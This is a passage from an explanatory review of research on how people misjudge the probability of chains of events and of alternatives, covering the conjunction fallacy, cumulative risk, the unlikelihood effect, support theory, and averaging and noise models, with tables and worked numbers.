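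| Rule that fitted best | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 139 |
| Multiply them | 21 |
| Repeat the lower one | 20 |
| Repeat the first one | 16 |
| Repeat the higher one | 8 |
| Repeat the second one | 2 |
| No rule fitted well | 45 |

People who read a short explanation of probability before judging the cases were about three times as likely to multiply as those who read it afterwards (16 of 130, compared with 5 of 121). Even so, nearly nine in ten of those who read it first did something else. Irvine also describes a 1978 experiment in which Goldsmith asked Norwegian law students about pieces of evidence in criminal cases, such as whether a cigarette lighter belonged to the defendant and whether the defendant had left it in a stolen car. The students' estimates for both being true were generally higher than their separate estimates implied, and different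 groups of students, too, combined the numbers in different ways.

People who break the conjunction rule more often in one task also seem to break it more often in another. The 43 people who made up their own events for Fischhoff had judged the landfill risks earlier in the session, and the correlation between how often they broke the rule in the two tasks was 0.58. This suggests that the tendency depends on the person as well as the problem, but two tasks on the same day can't show whether it lasts for years.

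Mood or temperament may play a part. In *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025) asked 162 people to imagine drawing three balls, with replacement, from a jar of 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones. People who felt more in control of their lives gave estimates that differed less between likely and unlikely results. In a second study, they asked 119 people to write about situations in which they would feel either powerful or powerless, and those who wrote about feeling powerful showed the same pattern. The differences were modest, and in the first study a typical difference in how in control people felt went with a shift of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

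In the same experiment, people overestimated every combination except three blues, which has a true chance of 73%. The average answer for "blue, blue, yellow" was only about 15 points below the answer for three blues. The true gap is 65 points if the balls have to come in that order, or 49 points if any order will do. (The wording in the first study was unclear about this, and the researchers corrected it in the second.) People's answers were therefore too close together, so they greatly overestimated the rare results but not the likely one. People may not overestimate a short chain of very probable events at all.

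### Money and feedback

Nilsson and colleagues offered participants a bonus for accuracy and still found large errors in their estimates for chains of events. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment had no unpaid group to show whether people judge chains worse when nothing depends on their answer.

Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues did include one. They divided 72 students into six groups and gave each student six problems like the one about Linda. Two groups earned $3 for each answer that obeyed the conjunction rule. In one of these groups, the experimenter sat beside the student with a stack of dollar bills and paid on the spot. Other groups received feedback, a hint that explained how to multiply probabilities, or both.

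Without money, feedback or a hint, 46% of answers broke the rule. The figure was 43% for students who collected their money at the end, 56% for those who received it immediately, and 53% for those given only the hint. No group improved over the six problems. With about twelve students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

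Tversky and Kahneman had run a bigger test with a larger prize. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to bet on a sequence of colours appearing somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so it is the worse bet, but the extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for a real $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing.

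Both experiments rewarded people only for respecting the conjunction rule, not for accuracy. Their failure to do even that suggests most of these students lacked a method rather than motivation. But the prizes were small, and nobody had the time or tools that a professional might have for an important forecast.

### Doctors, forecasters and the effect of a good story

Expertise in a subject doesn't reliably prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians short descriptions of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank several symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. On average, 91% of their rankings put a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom, such as breathlessness with partial paralysis, above the untypical symptom alone. The researchers asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood the question, and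 60 confirmed that they hadn't taken a symptom listed alone to mean that the patient had no others. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* counts three published studies in which physicians or medical students made this error.

Rankings don't show how large the error is. Tversky and Kahneman asked experts for numerical estimates at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension would happen in 1983.

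| Event in 1983 | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% |
| Soviet Union invades Poland, and US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
| Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. In both pairs, people gave the longer description a higher estimate, although it can't be more likely than the shorter one. Adding the invasion more than tripled the typical estimate.

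Tversky and Kahneman thought the added event had this effect because it supplied a cause. A person who reads about an invasion of Poland naturally asks how likely a diplomatic break would be if the invasion happened, and that probability may be quite high. The answer should also account for how unlikely the invasion itself is, but the high conditional estimate pulls the answer up.

One experiment gives some direct evidence that the connection between the events matters. Students were asked whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The combination was chosen by 58% of them. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, it no longer helped explain the heart attack, and only 29% chose the combination, although each fact was as common as before.

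The size of such effects depends heavily on the story. In 2001 Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study of the fallacy that used descriptions of Linda and of a man called James. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one later attempt to repeat it, on the page *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* In that attempt, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found the effect again for Linda but probably not for James.

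The Istanbul result is weaker evidence of overestimation than it may seem. No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so none contradicted themselves, and nobody knows the true probability of either event. The two estimates can't both be right, but we can't tell from the comparison which one is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the probability of the chain, or the others may have underestimated the probability of a diplomatic break because they had to think of possible causes themselves and didn't think of an invasion.

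## Judging whether at least one of many things will happen

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The years are alternatives, because a flood in any one of them is enough. Psychologists call the combined probability a cumulative risk.

In Fischhoff's spinner experiment, people's estimates for each set of spinners were too high, which partly hid how badly they judged the chance of at least one success. Researchers who study cumulative risk can avoid this problem by telling participants the risk for a single period, so that they only have to judge how it builds up over several.

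### One risk, many exposures

A small difference in yearly risk can become a large one over time. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, compare two drugs that harm 1% and 3% of their users each year. Over ten years the risks are 9.6% and 26.3%, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to nearly 17.

People often fail to see this growth. McCloy and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which Shaklee and Fischhoff asked about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives. Only half the participants realised that this chance keeps falling over time, and many of those who did underestimated how fast it falls. If a method works for 90% of users each year and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding pregnancy for five years is 59%. Someone who thinks it stays at 90% will put the chance of at least one pregnancy at 10% instead of 41%.

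In four studies published in 1997, Doyle asked similar questions about contraceptives and natural hazards. One hazard had a 0.5% chance of hitting the participant's house in any year, which Doyle also expressed as 5 homes in every 1,000. Participants estimated the chance of at least one hit over periods ranging from a month to 50 years. McCloy and colleagues report that 16% of participants failed to see that the cumulative risk from natural hazards rises steadily with time, and 28% failed to see this for contraceptives.

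None of Doyle's participants used the correct rule for these questions. Most often, they multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years, which amounts to adding it once for each year. Some repeated the yearly figure whatever the period. The two methods give very different answers:

| | 1% a year for 10 years | 5% a year for 10 years | 5% a year for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of at least one hit | 9.6% | 40% | 72% |
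| Repeating the yearly figure | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Adding the yearly figure for each year | 10% | 50% | 125% |

Repeating the yearly figure always gives too low an answer. Adding the yearly figures gives too high an answer because it double-counts houses that flood more than once, but the error hardly matters until the total becomes large. Some of Doyle's participants gave answers above 100%, and others abandoned the method when they reached that point.

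Some people may therefore underestimate a cumulative risk while others overestimate it. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) found this split in an online survey about floods, reported in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*. They randomly assigned people to start either by judging cumulative risks or by making choices about them. The judgements fell into two clusters, because one group of people severely underestimated the risk and another moderately overestimated it. We would expect this if some people gave the yearly risk as their answer and others added the yearly risks together.

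An average can mislead when answers split like this. A 1% yearly risk comes to 39.5% over 50 years. If half the respondents said 1% and half said 50%, the mean would be 25.5%, even though no respondent gave that answer.

People who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices about insurance. Telling people the cumulative risk for the relevant period instead of the yearly risk improved both their estimates and their choices.

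### Practice and step-by-step questions

McCloy and colleagues tried to help people work out the answer themselves. They gave 37 people, mostly students in Dublin, problems such as one about an eye infection that affects 30% of a village each year. Using pencil and paper, the participants had to say how many of 1,000 villagers would escape infection for one, two and three years.

About half of them answered questions that focused on the people still unharmed, such as how many of the 700 villagers who escape in the first year also escape in the second. The rest answered questions about all 1,000 villagers every time. In all, 343 villagers escape in all three years, so the correct answer is that 657 fall ill at least once. Across three problems of this kind, people who had focused on the unharmed villagers answered the "at least once" question correctly 2.1 times on average, compared with 1.1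 times for the others.

Their rough work showed two errors. In 19% of cases, people subtracted the same number each year. For the eye infection, that means subtracting 300 villagers a year, which gives a 90% chance of falling ill at least once instead of the correct 66%. In another 14% of cases, they assumed that the number who escaped stayed the same, which leaves the chance at 30%. Describing the risk as "30 out of every 100 people" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference.

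Feedback can also improve people's estimates without teaching them the rule. In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) showed students a whisky production line with four independent steps, each with its own chance of an error. If those chances are 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one error is 52%. Adding the four chances gives 65%, and averaging them gives 16%.

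Before any feedback, most students gave answers that were too low, as if they were averaging. Sixty rounds with the correct answer shown each time made them much more accurate, though someone estimating the chance of a rare disaster doesn't get that practice. In a task about viruses in the blood, which followed the same formula, most students' answers still looked like the result of adding. Some seemed to add the figures and report a fixed share of the total, such as 80%, and two stopped at a ceiling of about 70%. These shortcuts work well for the range of problems the students practised.

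### Does the group include at least one?

The formula for yearly risks also gives the chance that a group includes at least one member of a minority. If 7% of students are gay or bisexual, a randomly chosen class of 30 has an 89% chance of including at least one. In *Probability of minority inclusion is underestimated*, Niimi (2024) found that people judged this kind of probability even less accurately than a cumulative risk. Niimi had thought they might judge it more accurately, because they have everyday experience of groups.

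In the first experiment, 429 online workers in Japan each answered five questions. For one question, they read that 20% of people have a certain blood type and estimated the chance that a group of 30 people includes at least one person with it. The correct answer is 99.9%. The median answer was 20%, and 91% of the answers were too low.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because any whole number below 100 would have been too low. But people did almost as badly on a question without this problem. When 3% of people have a trait, the chance that a group of 30 includes at least one of them is 60%, and 85% of the answers were below that.

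Prejudice doesn't seem to explain the result. Niimi found that estimates were no lower for gay and bisexual students or people with colour deficiency than for people with perfect pitch or synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another. People also underestimated the chance that at least one person in a group would carry an invented gene. In a real classroom of 51 people, the median estimate of the chance that at least one of them carried a real gene found in 7% of Japanese people was 7%, while the correct answer was 97.5%.

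Many participants seem to have answered an easier question. On the blood-type problem, 18% answered "20", the percentage of people with that blood type. Another 16% answered "6", the average number of people with it in a group of 30. This average can be a useful clue, because a group expected to contain six such people almost certainly contains at least one. In later experiments, a few people reasoned this way and gave high answers. Others wrote the average down as though it were a percentage.

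This may mean they had misread the question, so Niimi changed "even one" to "at least one" and put a percent sign next to the answer box, but the answers stayed low. The same experiment tested several other versions of the problem, each on a different group of people.

| Question, with a 7% chance in each of 30 cases | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a class of 30 includes at least one gay or bisexual student | 88.7% | 7% |
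| Number of such classes, out of 100, that include at least one | 88.7 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one headache in 30 days on a medicine | 88.7% | 11% |
| Chance that a class of 30 includes no gay or bisexual student | 11.3% | 40% |

People did a little better on the headache question than on the class question, although both require the same calculation. Most answers were still too low, 78% for the headache and 85% for the class.

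The answers about a class with no gay or bisexual students show how much the wording can matter. A 40% chance of none implies a 60% chance of at least one, but people who estimated the chance of at least one typically said 7%. Both wordings typically led people to underestimate the chance that the minority was present, but the median error was 82 points when Niimi asked about the set of alternatives and 29 points when Niimi asked about the equivalent chain.

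People also found it hard to take the size of the group into account. Niimi asked some participants to imagine a job fair without saying how many students were there, and those who imagined a larger crowd didn't give clearly higher answers. Asking an easier question first, about whether a train carriage with 30 passengers includes at least one man or at least one woman, didn't help.

Difficulty with arithmetic explains only part of this, because most students didn't know which calculation to do. In a group of 48 students who had computers, only four used the correct method for any of the questions. Niimi then asked them how they would solve such a question as a maths problem, without calculating the answer, and six described the right method. When Niimi gave them the formula, 60% got the right answer, and another 15% calculated the chance of none but forgot to subtract it from 100%.

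Participants may not have been very confident in their answers. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average confidence was about 2 or lower in every version of the class question. In a later experiment, Niimi asked people for the chance that a group of 80 includes someone with colour deficiency, which affects 3% of the population. The median answer was 4%. Other participants were told that the true figure was 91%, and on average they found it slightly more believable than not, so people who gave low answers probably didn't hold them firmly.

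### When listing the routes lowers the estimate

An outcome can also come about by several routes. For example, a person might catch an infection from any of seven kinds of flea. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judge an outcome less likely when they see each route listed with its own small probability. They called this the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data from those experiments and ran six new ones.

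In the best-studied version, everyone reads that each person has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group then reads that 58% of people catch it from a single kind of flea. The other group reads a list of seven kinds, with 8% of people catching it from one, 10% from another and so on, adding up to 58%. Everyone then uses a slider to show how likely people are to get the infection "in total". On average, those who saw the list choose a lower point.

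Unlike with yearly risks, adding is exactly right here, because the experiment puts each infected person under only one kind of flea.

Karmarkar and Kupor thought that each small number makes people think the outcome is unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues suspected that some people lost track of the total or combined the numbers wrongly. They looked at the spread of the original answers and found that, in many of the experiments, most people who had seen the list still answered close to the true total, while a small group gave very low answers. The two conditions usually differed most among the lowest 10% to 30% of answers, so the list may have lowered the average without changing most people's estimates.

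In their first experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked 192 people to explain their answers. Of those who had seen the list, 61% mentioned the 58% figure, compared with 84% of those who hadn't. The list made no detectable difference among people who mentioned that figure, but a very large one among people who didn't. Some participants had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%. However, people may have made up an explanation to fit the answer they had already given, so the researchers also tested whether making the numbers easier to understand would shrink the effect.

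They tried two kinds of help. Some participants saw a pie chart of the routes. Others first solved a similar problem, working out how many people in a town owned a car from the percentages who owned each make. The table shows the size of the unlikelihood effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What people read | No help | Pie chart | Practice problem |
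|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of flea, total 58% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 21 ways a vitamin deficiency can harm the immune system, total 96% | 1.39 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Two kinds of pollen, total 86% | 0.85 | Not tested | 0.37 |

With the fleas, the practice problem removed the effect. The pie chart reduced it, and the rest disappeared when the researchers excluded people who couldn't remember the total.

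The vitamin experiment is harder to interpret. One group read the total, "96%". The other group saw a list of 21 routes without the total, so they would have had to add 21 numbers to find it. Only eight of them later gave the exact sum. Much of the difference between the groups may therefore show only that people don't add up 21 numbers in their heads unless asked.

The pollen experiment gives better evidence that something else is involved. Participants read that the total was 86% and that the two kinds of pollen accounted for 46% and 40%. These numbers are easy to add, but a moderate effect remained even after participants had practised. Ingendahl and colleagues accept that the small numbers may sometimes make people think of an outcome as unlikely, as Karmarkar and Kupor proposed.

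The question may also have confused some people. In another experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately about catching the infection from "a specific flea" and from "any type of flea". The list strongly lowered answers about a specific flea but had no effect on answers about any type. Some participants in the main experiments may therefore have thought the question was about one flea and answered it sensibly.

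Adding a second way for something to go wrong can make people less worried. Mourali and Yang, in *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, found that people judge a medicine with one likely and one unlikely side effect to be less risky than a medicine with only the likely one. If a medicine has a 40% chance of causing nausea and an independent 2% chance of causing a rash, the chance of at least one side effect is 41.2%, but a person who averages the two figures gets 21%.

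### When naming the routes raises the estimate

Other research suggests that people underestimate how likely an outcome is when nobody lists the ways it could happen. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged on each branch.

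On average, people who saw the full diagram put 39% of failures on the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism, and 7.8% under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without those three branches. They should have put about 47% under "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow fully for missing branches.

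People therefore gave the same causes more than three times as large a share when the diagram named them. This shows that people overlook causes missing from a list. It doesn't directly show that a longer list makes them think the car is more likely to fail, because the car had already failed to start and the shares had to add up to 100%. Some participants may also have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, which would make a low figure for "all other problems" reasonable.

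Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

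P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A broad description never has more support than its parts have combined when someone names them separately, and it often has less. Suppose "the machine breaks down" has a support of 2 and "the machine keeps running" has a support of 6. The judged chance of a breakdown is 2/8, or 25%. If "the motor fails" and "the power fails" have a support of 1.5 each, naming them raises the support for a breakdown to 3 and the judged chance to 3/9, or 33%, even though the actual chance hasn't changed.

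In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked about the causes of death in the United States. People typically put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When people were asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so naming the parts brought the total closer to the truth. However, the 73% is a sum of separate estimates, not anyone's judgement of the whole, and such a sum can be too high just because each estimate is a little high.

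Naming more things doesn't always raise an estimate steadily, either. *One too many?* describes an experiment in which people judged the risk in a scenario with up to three risk factors. Their judgements were almost the same for zero, one and two factors, but much higher for three.

### Known totals and forgotten routes

The flea and car experiments differ in two important ways. In the flea experiments, the researchers gave participants every route and its probability, so participants couldn't overlook one. In the car experiment, people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and those who saw the shorter diagram had to think of the missing causes without help.

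| Experiment | Who supplied the probabilities? | Could people overlook a route? | Effect of naming the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of flea | The researchers | No | Lower estimate |
| Kinds of pollen | The researchers | No | Lower estimate |
| Causes of a car's failure to start | The participants | Yes | Larger share for the named causes |
| Causes of death | The participants | Yes | Higher total when researchers added the estimates |

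The two features changed together, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each one matters. A better test would name routes that people tend to overlook and show the probabilities of those routes to only some of the participants. If seeing small numbers makes an outcome seem unlikely, participants who see them should give lower estimates than those who see only the names.

The flea result may also be consistent with support theory. Ingendahl and colleagues point out that a later version of the theory (Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1997) predicts that naming the routes can lower an estimate under certain conditions. This could happen when the routes are so similar that people lump them back together. Seven kinds of flea seem easier to lump together than a flat battery and an act of vandalism.

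The choice of comparison group matters as well. In every experiment on the unlikelihood effect, the people who didn't see a list of small probabilities were told the total instead. Those who saw the list learned nothing useful beyond that total, and could go wrong in several ways. But nobody can tell most forecasters the total, whether they are judging the chance that a company will fail or reading a list of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

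If an outcome can happen through six independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 26%. A forecaster who has thought of only two routes and combines them correctly will say about 10%. Once they see all six with their probabilities, they can say 26%, or 30% if they add the probabilities. A forecaster who averages will say 5% whether they know about two routes or six. The list helps a forecaster who can combine the probabilities and doesn't hurt one who averages them, although both would do better if they knew the overall chance.

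A higher estimate can also be less accurate. Like Fischhoff's participants, a forecaster may overestimate each small chance, and combining those estimates correctly then gives a total that is too high. If 20 independent routes to a disaster each have a true chance of 0.2% and the forecaster estimates each at 1%, the estimated chance of disaster is 18%, while the true chance is 3.9%.

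## Why the errors occur: anchoring, averaging and noise

Psychologists have proposed several procedures that would lead people to overestimate the probability of chains and underestimate that of alternatives. The procedures give similar answers for many of the problems in the experiments, but very different ones for chains that have many stages or will probably succeed.

### Starting from one number

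Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people anchor on the probability of a single component. They don't specify how far people adjust from that anchor, so any answer between 48% and 90% for the seven-step plan fits the explanation. They also don't specify which component people start from when the probabilities differ.

Gneezy (1996), in *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, studied random walks with positive drift, which are neither chains nor sets of alternatives. In such a walk, a quantity goes up or down at each stage but is more likely to go up. Suppose a share price has a 60% chance of rising by $1 at each stage and otherwise falls by $1. The chance that it is above its starting price is 60% after one stage, 73% after nine and 98% after 99. Gneezy told people the chances for each stage and asked them to judge the chances in the long run. Their answers stayed close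 to the single-stage figures, so they underestimated the chance of long-run success.

Anchoring predicts this result, but a person who averages a long row of 60% chances, or simply repeats the number in the question, would also answer 60%. The result shows that people rely heavily on the probability given for each stage, but it doesn't establish that they start from that number and adjust.

Fisk and colleagues proposed a more specific version, in which most people start from the less likely component when they judge a chain and from the more likely one when they judge alternatives. They then adjust up or down by a nearly random amount. An upward adjustment for a chain produces the conjunction fallacy.

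Fisk and colleagues think people learn from experience which component to start from. If one boy turns up for football 20% of the time and his opponent 85% of the time, their friends will notice that having a game depends mainly on the first boy.

They tested this account in two studies. In the first, 80 people judged five characters, including Linda. The less likely component predicted people's answers for the chain, and the more likely one had no detectable influence. In the second, 60 people judged 12 pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy and cold". The less likely component accounted for 41% of the variation in answers for the chain and the more likely one for 6%.

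Correct multiplication produces a similar pattern, so these figures don't show that people ignore the more likely component. If the components are 50% and 90%, raising the lower one by ten points adds nine points to the product, while raising the higher one by ten points adds five. When Fisk and colleagues simulated people who calculated correctly, the less likely component accounted for 55% to 58% of the variation and the other for at most 2%. They also analysed each person in the weather study separately, but 12 answers per person were too few to conclude much from. For 25 of the 60 people, neither component had a detectable influence on their estimate for the chain.

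### Averaging the components

A second explanation is that people use both components but average them when they should multiply. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, developed this into the configural weighted average, in which a component's weight depends on whether it is the higher or the lower of the two. With the standard weights, the rules are:

Judged P(A and B) = 0.8 × lower + 0.2 × higher

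Judged P(A or B) = 0.2 × lower + 0.8 × higher

For two independent events with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the first rule gives 58%, but the correct answer is 45%. The second rule gives 82%, but the correct answer is 95%.

An average always lies between the numbers that go into it. Someone who judges the probability of a combination by averaging the probabilities of its two components will therefore commit both the conjunction and disjunction fallacies whenever those probabilities differ. Adding a likely event to an unlikely one will make the combination seem more probable than the unlikely event alone, as it did with the feminist bank teller.

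People may average because it is easier. Nilsson and colleagues describe the process as adding a large part of the smaller number to a small part of the larger one, which strains memory less than multiplying. Juslin and colleagues cite evidence from many other kinds of judgement that people tend to weight and add pieces of information, even though many rules of probability require multiplication.

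Averaging can also be useful when people know the component probabilities only approximately. *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, by Sundh and Denrell, describes earlier work finding that in such cases weighted averages correlate better with the true probabilities of chains than products do.

In the marble experiments in Basel, Nilsson and colleagues checked whether weighted averaging or multiplication came closer to each student's answers. Averaging came closer for 18 of the 21 students who had to remember their estimates for the single marbles, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see them. This supports the idea that people average partly because multiplying from memory is hard. But the comparison included only these two methods, so a student who used a different one was still counted under whichever came closer.

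Some of the evidence on alternatives comes from rankings. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked 174 students to rank events by likelihood. One problem involved a peace treaty between Syria and Israel and the television ratings of Bill Cosby's show. Of the students who thought one of the two events likely and the other unlikely, 78% ranked "A or B" between them, where an average would fall. Only 11% correctly ranked it first.

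Across all the problems, students ranked "A or B" below at least one of its components more than 80% of the time. Some students saw the wording "A or B, or both", and it made no difference, so reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" doesn't explain these errors.

### Where the numbers come from

Both of these explanations start with probabilities for the components, but people often have to judge events without being given any. In *Naive probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) proposed an account of how people come up with these probabilities, and wrote a computer program that follows it.

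Suppose someone wants to judge whether Apple will make a profit this year. They recall that Apple is well managed and that most well-managed companies are profitable. They picture a few such companies, and the share that are profitable sets a pointer on a mental line that runs from "impossible" to "certain". The line has only about eight steps. If a second piece of evidence suggests a different position, the two pointers move towards each other until they meet.

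In this account, people intuitively estimate the probability of both "A and B" and "A or B" by roughly averaging the probabilities of A and B, so 90% and 50% give 70% in either case. When people think more deliberately, they may multiply or add the probabilities they have already given.

Khemlani and colleagues tested this with real possibilities, such as the use of a nuclear weapon in a terrorist attack within ten years. When 42 people estimated the probability of "A and B" before those of A and B separately, their answers were close to the product of their two separate estimates 25% of the time. When they judged "A and B" last, their answers were close to the product 42% of the time. A second experiment asked 41 people about "A or B or both". Their answers were close to the sum of their separate estimates only 3% to 5% of the time, whichever question came first.

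The average answers suggest that people distinguish "and" from "or", which plain averaging would not do. In the first experiment, people gave the components 38% and 37% on average, and the chain 29%. In the second, they gave the components 41% and 36%, and the alternatives 43%. Plain averaging would have put both compound events at about 38%. Occasional multiplication could explain some of the drop for chains, but people added too rarely for addition to explain much of the rise for alternatives. Weighting the components differently for "and" and "or" would move the answers in these directions.

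### Sound reasoning from a faulty memory

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) argued that people estimate probabilities with a correct rule, counting how often an event occurs among remembered cases, but sometimes misread a memory.

Suppose someone remembers 100 days and wants to know how often it rains. Each time they check a day, there is a 10% chance that they misread a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy.

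| Days that were really rainy | Rainy days read correctly | Dry days misread as rainy | Estimated chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| 90 | 81 | 1 | 82% |

When rain is rare, there are many dry days to misread and few rainy ones, so the mistakes raise the estimate. When rain is common, they lower it. At 50% the two kinds of mistake cancel out. If P is the share of rainy days and d is the chance of misreading a day, the expected estimate is

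(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Costello and Watts assume that people are as likely to make a mistake when checking for "cold and rainy" as when checking for "rainy". In their model, these mistakes pull average estimates toward 50%, so people overestimate the many chains that are unlikely and underestimate the many sets of alternatives that are likely. For two independent events with probabilities of 90% and 50%, a 10% error rate leads to an average estimate of 46% for the chain (the true figure is 45%) and 86% for the alternatives (the true figure is 95%).

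The model also explains why estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. If an event covers n separate possibilities, each estimate includes an upward push of d, so the total exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, the estimates for three parts added up to 15 points more than the estimate for the whole. An error rate (d) of 7.5% would produce that gap.

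Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) reached the same formula in *The Bayesian Sampler* without assuming any misreading. In their model, people recall or imagine a few cases, then adjust their estimate because a small sample can mislead. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and hits it shouldn't conclude that they will always hit. A sensible correction is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which gives two hits in three.

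If a person samples N cases and adds β imaginary cases of each kind, the expected estimate is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight samples and one imaginary case of each kind, this comes to 0.8 × P + 0.1, the same average estimate that Costello and Watts's model gives for a 10% error rate. Costello and Watts treat the pull towards 50% as the result of mistakes, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as a reasonable precaution that makes each estimate more accurate on average but makes a person's estimates inconsistent with one another.

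### A test that both averaging and noise can pass

Costello and Watts tested their model by combining four of a person's estimates:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

By the addition rule, the probabilities of two events, minus the probability that both occur and the probability that at least one occurs, should equal zero. If noise distorts all four estimates in the same way, the errors cancel and the result is still zero. For independent events with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the noise model predicts estimates of 82% and 50% for the separate events, 46% for both and 86% for at least one, and 82 + 50 − 46 − 86 = 0. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found that the average result was "strikingly close" to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. They argued that if people relied on rules of thumb, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel so closely.

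However, the configural weighted average predicts the same thing. It gives 58% and 82% for the compound events, which add up to 140%, as do the components. The two sums always match because each component gets a weight of 0.8 in one rule and 0.2 in the other. Costello and Watts (2016) later acknowledged in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that supporters of averaging had pointed this out. The result is evidence against some explanations, but it doesn't distinguish between these two.

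We can apply the same test to the five characters in Fisk and colleagues' first study. The table uses the average answers of the 40 people who judged "A or B or both". Ollie has a degree in violin performance, and he may give music lessons and may be an expert mountaineer. Tom, a man from a health survey, may be over 55 and may have had a heart attack. Rick may be athletic and may be under 25. We calculated the weighted averages and the four-estimate results from the published means.

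| Character | Lower and higher component | Judged "and" | Weighted average for "and" | Judged "or" | Weighted average for "or" | Four-estimate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie | 31%, 72% | 38% | 39% | 62% | 64% | 2 |
| Linda | 35%, 69% | 40% | 41% | 62% | 62% | 1 |
| Bill | 25%, 66% | 31% | 33% | 61% | 58% | −1 |
| Tom | 38%, 47% | 40% | 40% | 58% | 45% | −12 |
| Rick | 39%, 47% | 41% | 41% | 59% | 45% | −14 |

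The weighted average comes within three points of people's answers for all five chains. It does nearly as well for three of the sets of alternatives, but it is 13 or 14 points too low for Tom and Rick. In those two cases, people judged "A or B" more likely than either component, and an average can't be higher than both components. The four-estimate result is also far from zero for Tom and Rick, so the simplest version of the noise model doesn't fit them either.

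Fisk and colleagues also looked at individual answers. The addition rule implies that the gap between the probabilities of the chain and its less likely component must equal the gap between the probabilities of the alternatives and the more likely component. For independent components of 90% and 50%, both gaps are five points. But across people, the two gaps were not significantly correlated for any of the five characters, and were correlated for only two of the 12 pairs of weather events. We would expect this if people make a separate, nearly random adjustment each time. Averaging and noise both predict a correlation, but Fisk and colleagues concede that large random errors could hide it.

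### Where the predictions differ

Averaging and noise predict very different results for some of the earlier experiments, though these weren't designed to compare the two. The table assumes a 10% error rate for the noise model. The components of each event all have the same probability, so any weighted average of them equals that probability.

| Event | True chance | Averaging | Noise | What people did |
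|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 47.8% | 90% | 48.3% | Preferred it to a 50% bet |
| At least one red in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52.2% | 10% | 51.7% | Preferred a 50% bet |
| Three half-black spinners all land on black | 12.5% | 50% | 20% | Said 34% on average |
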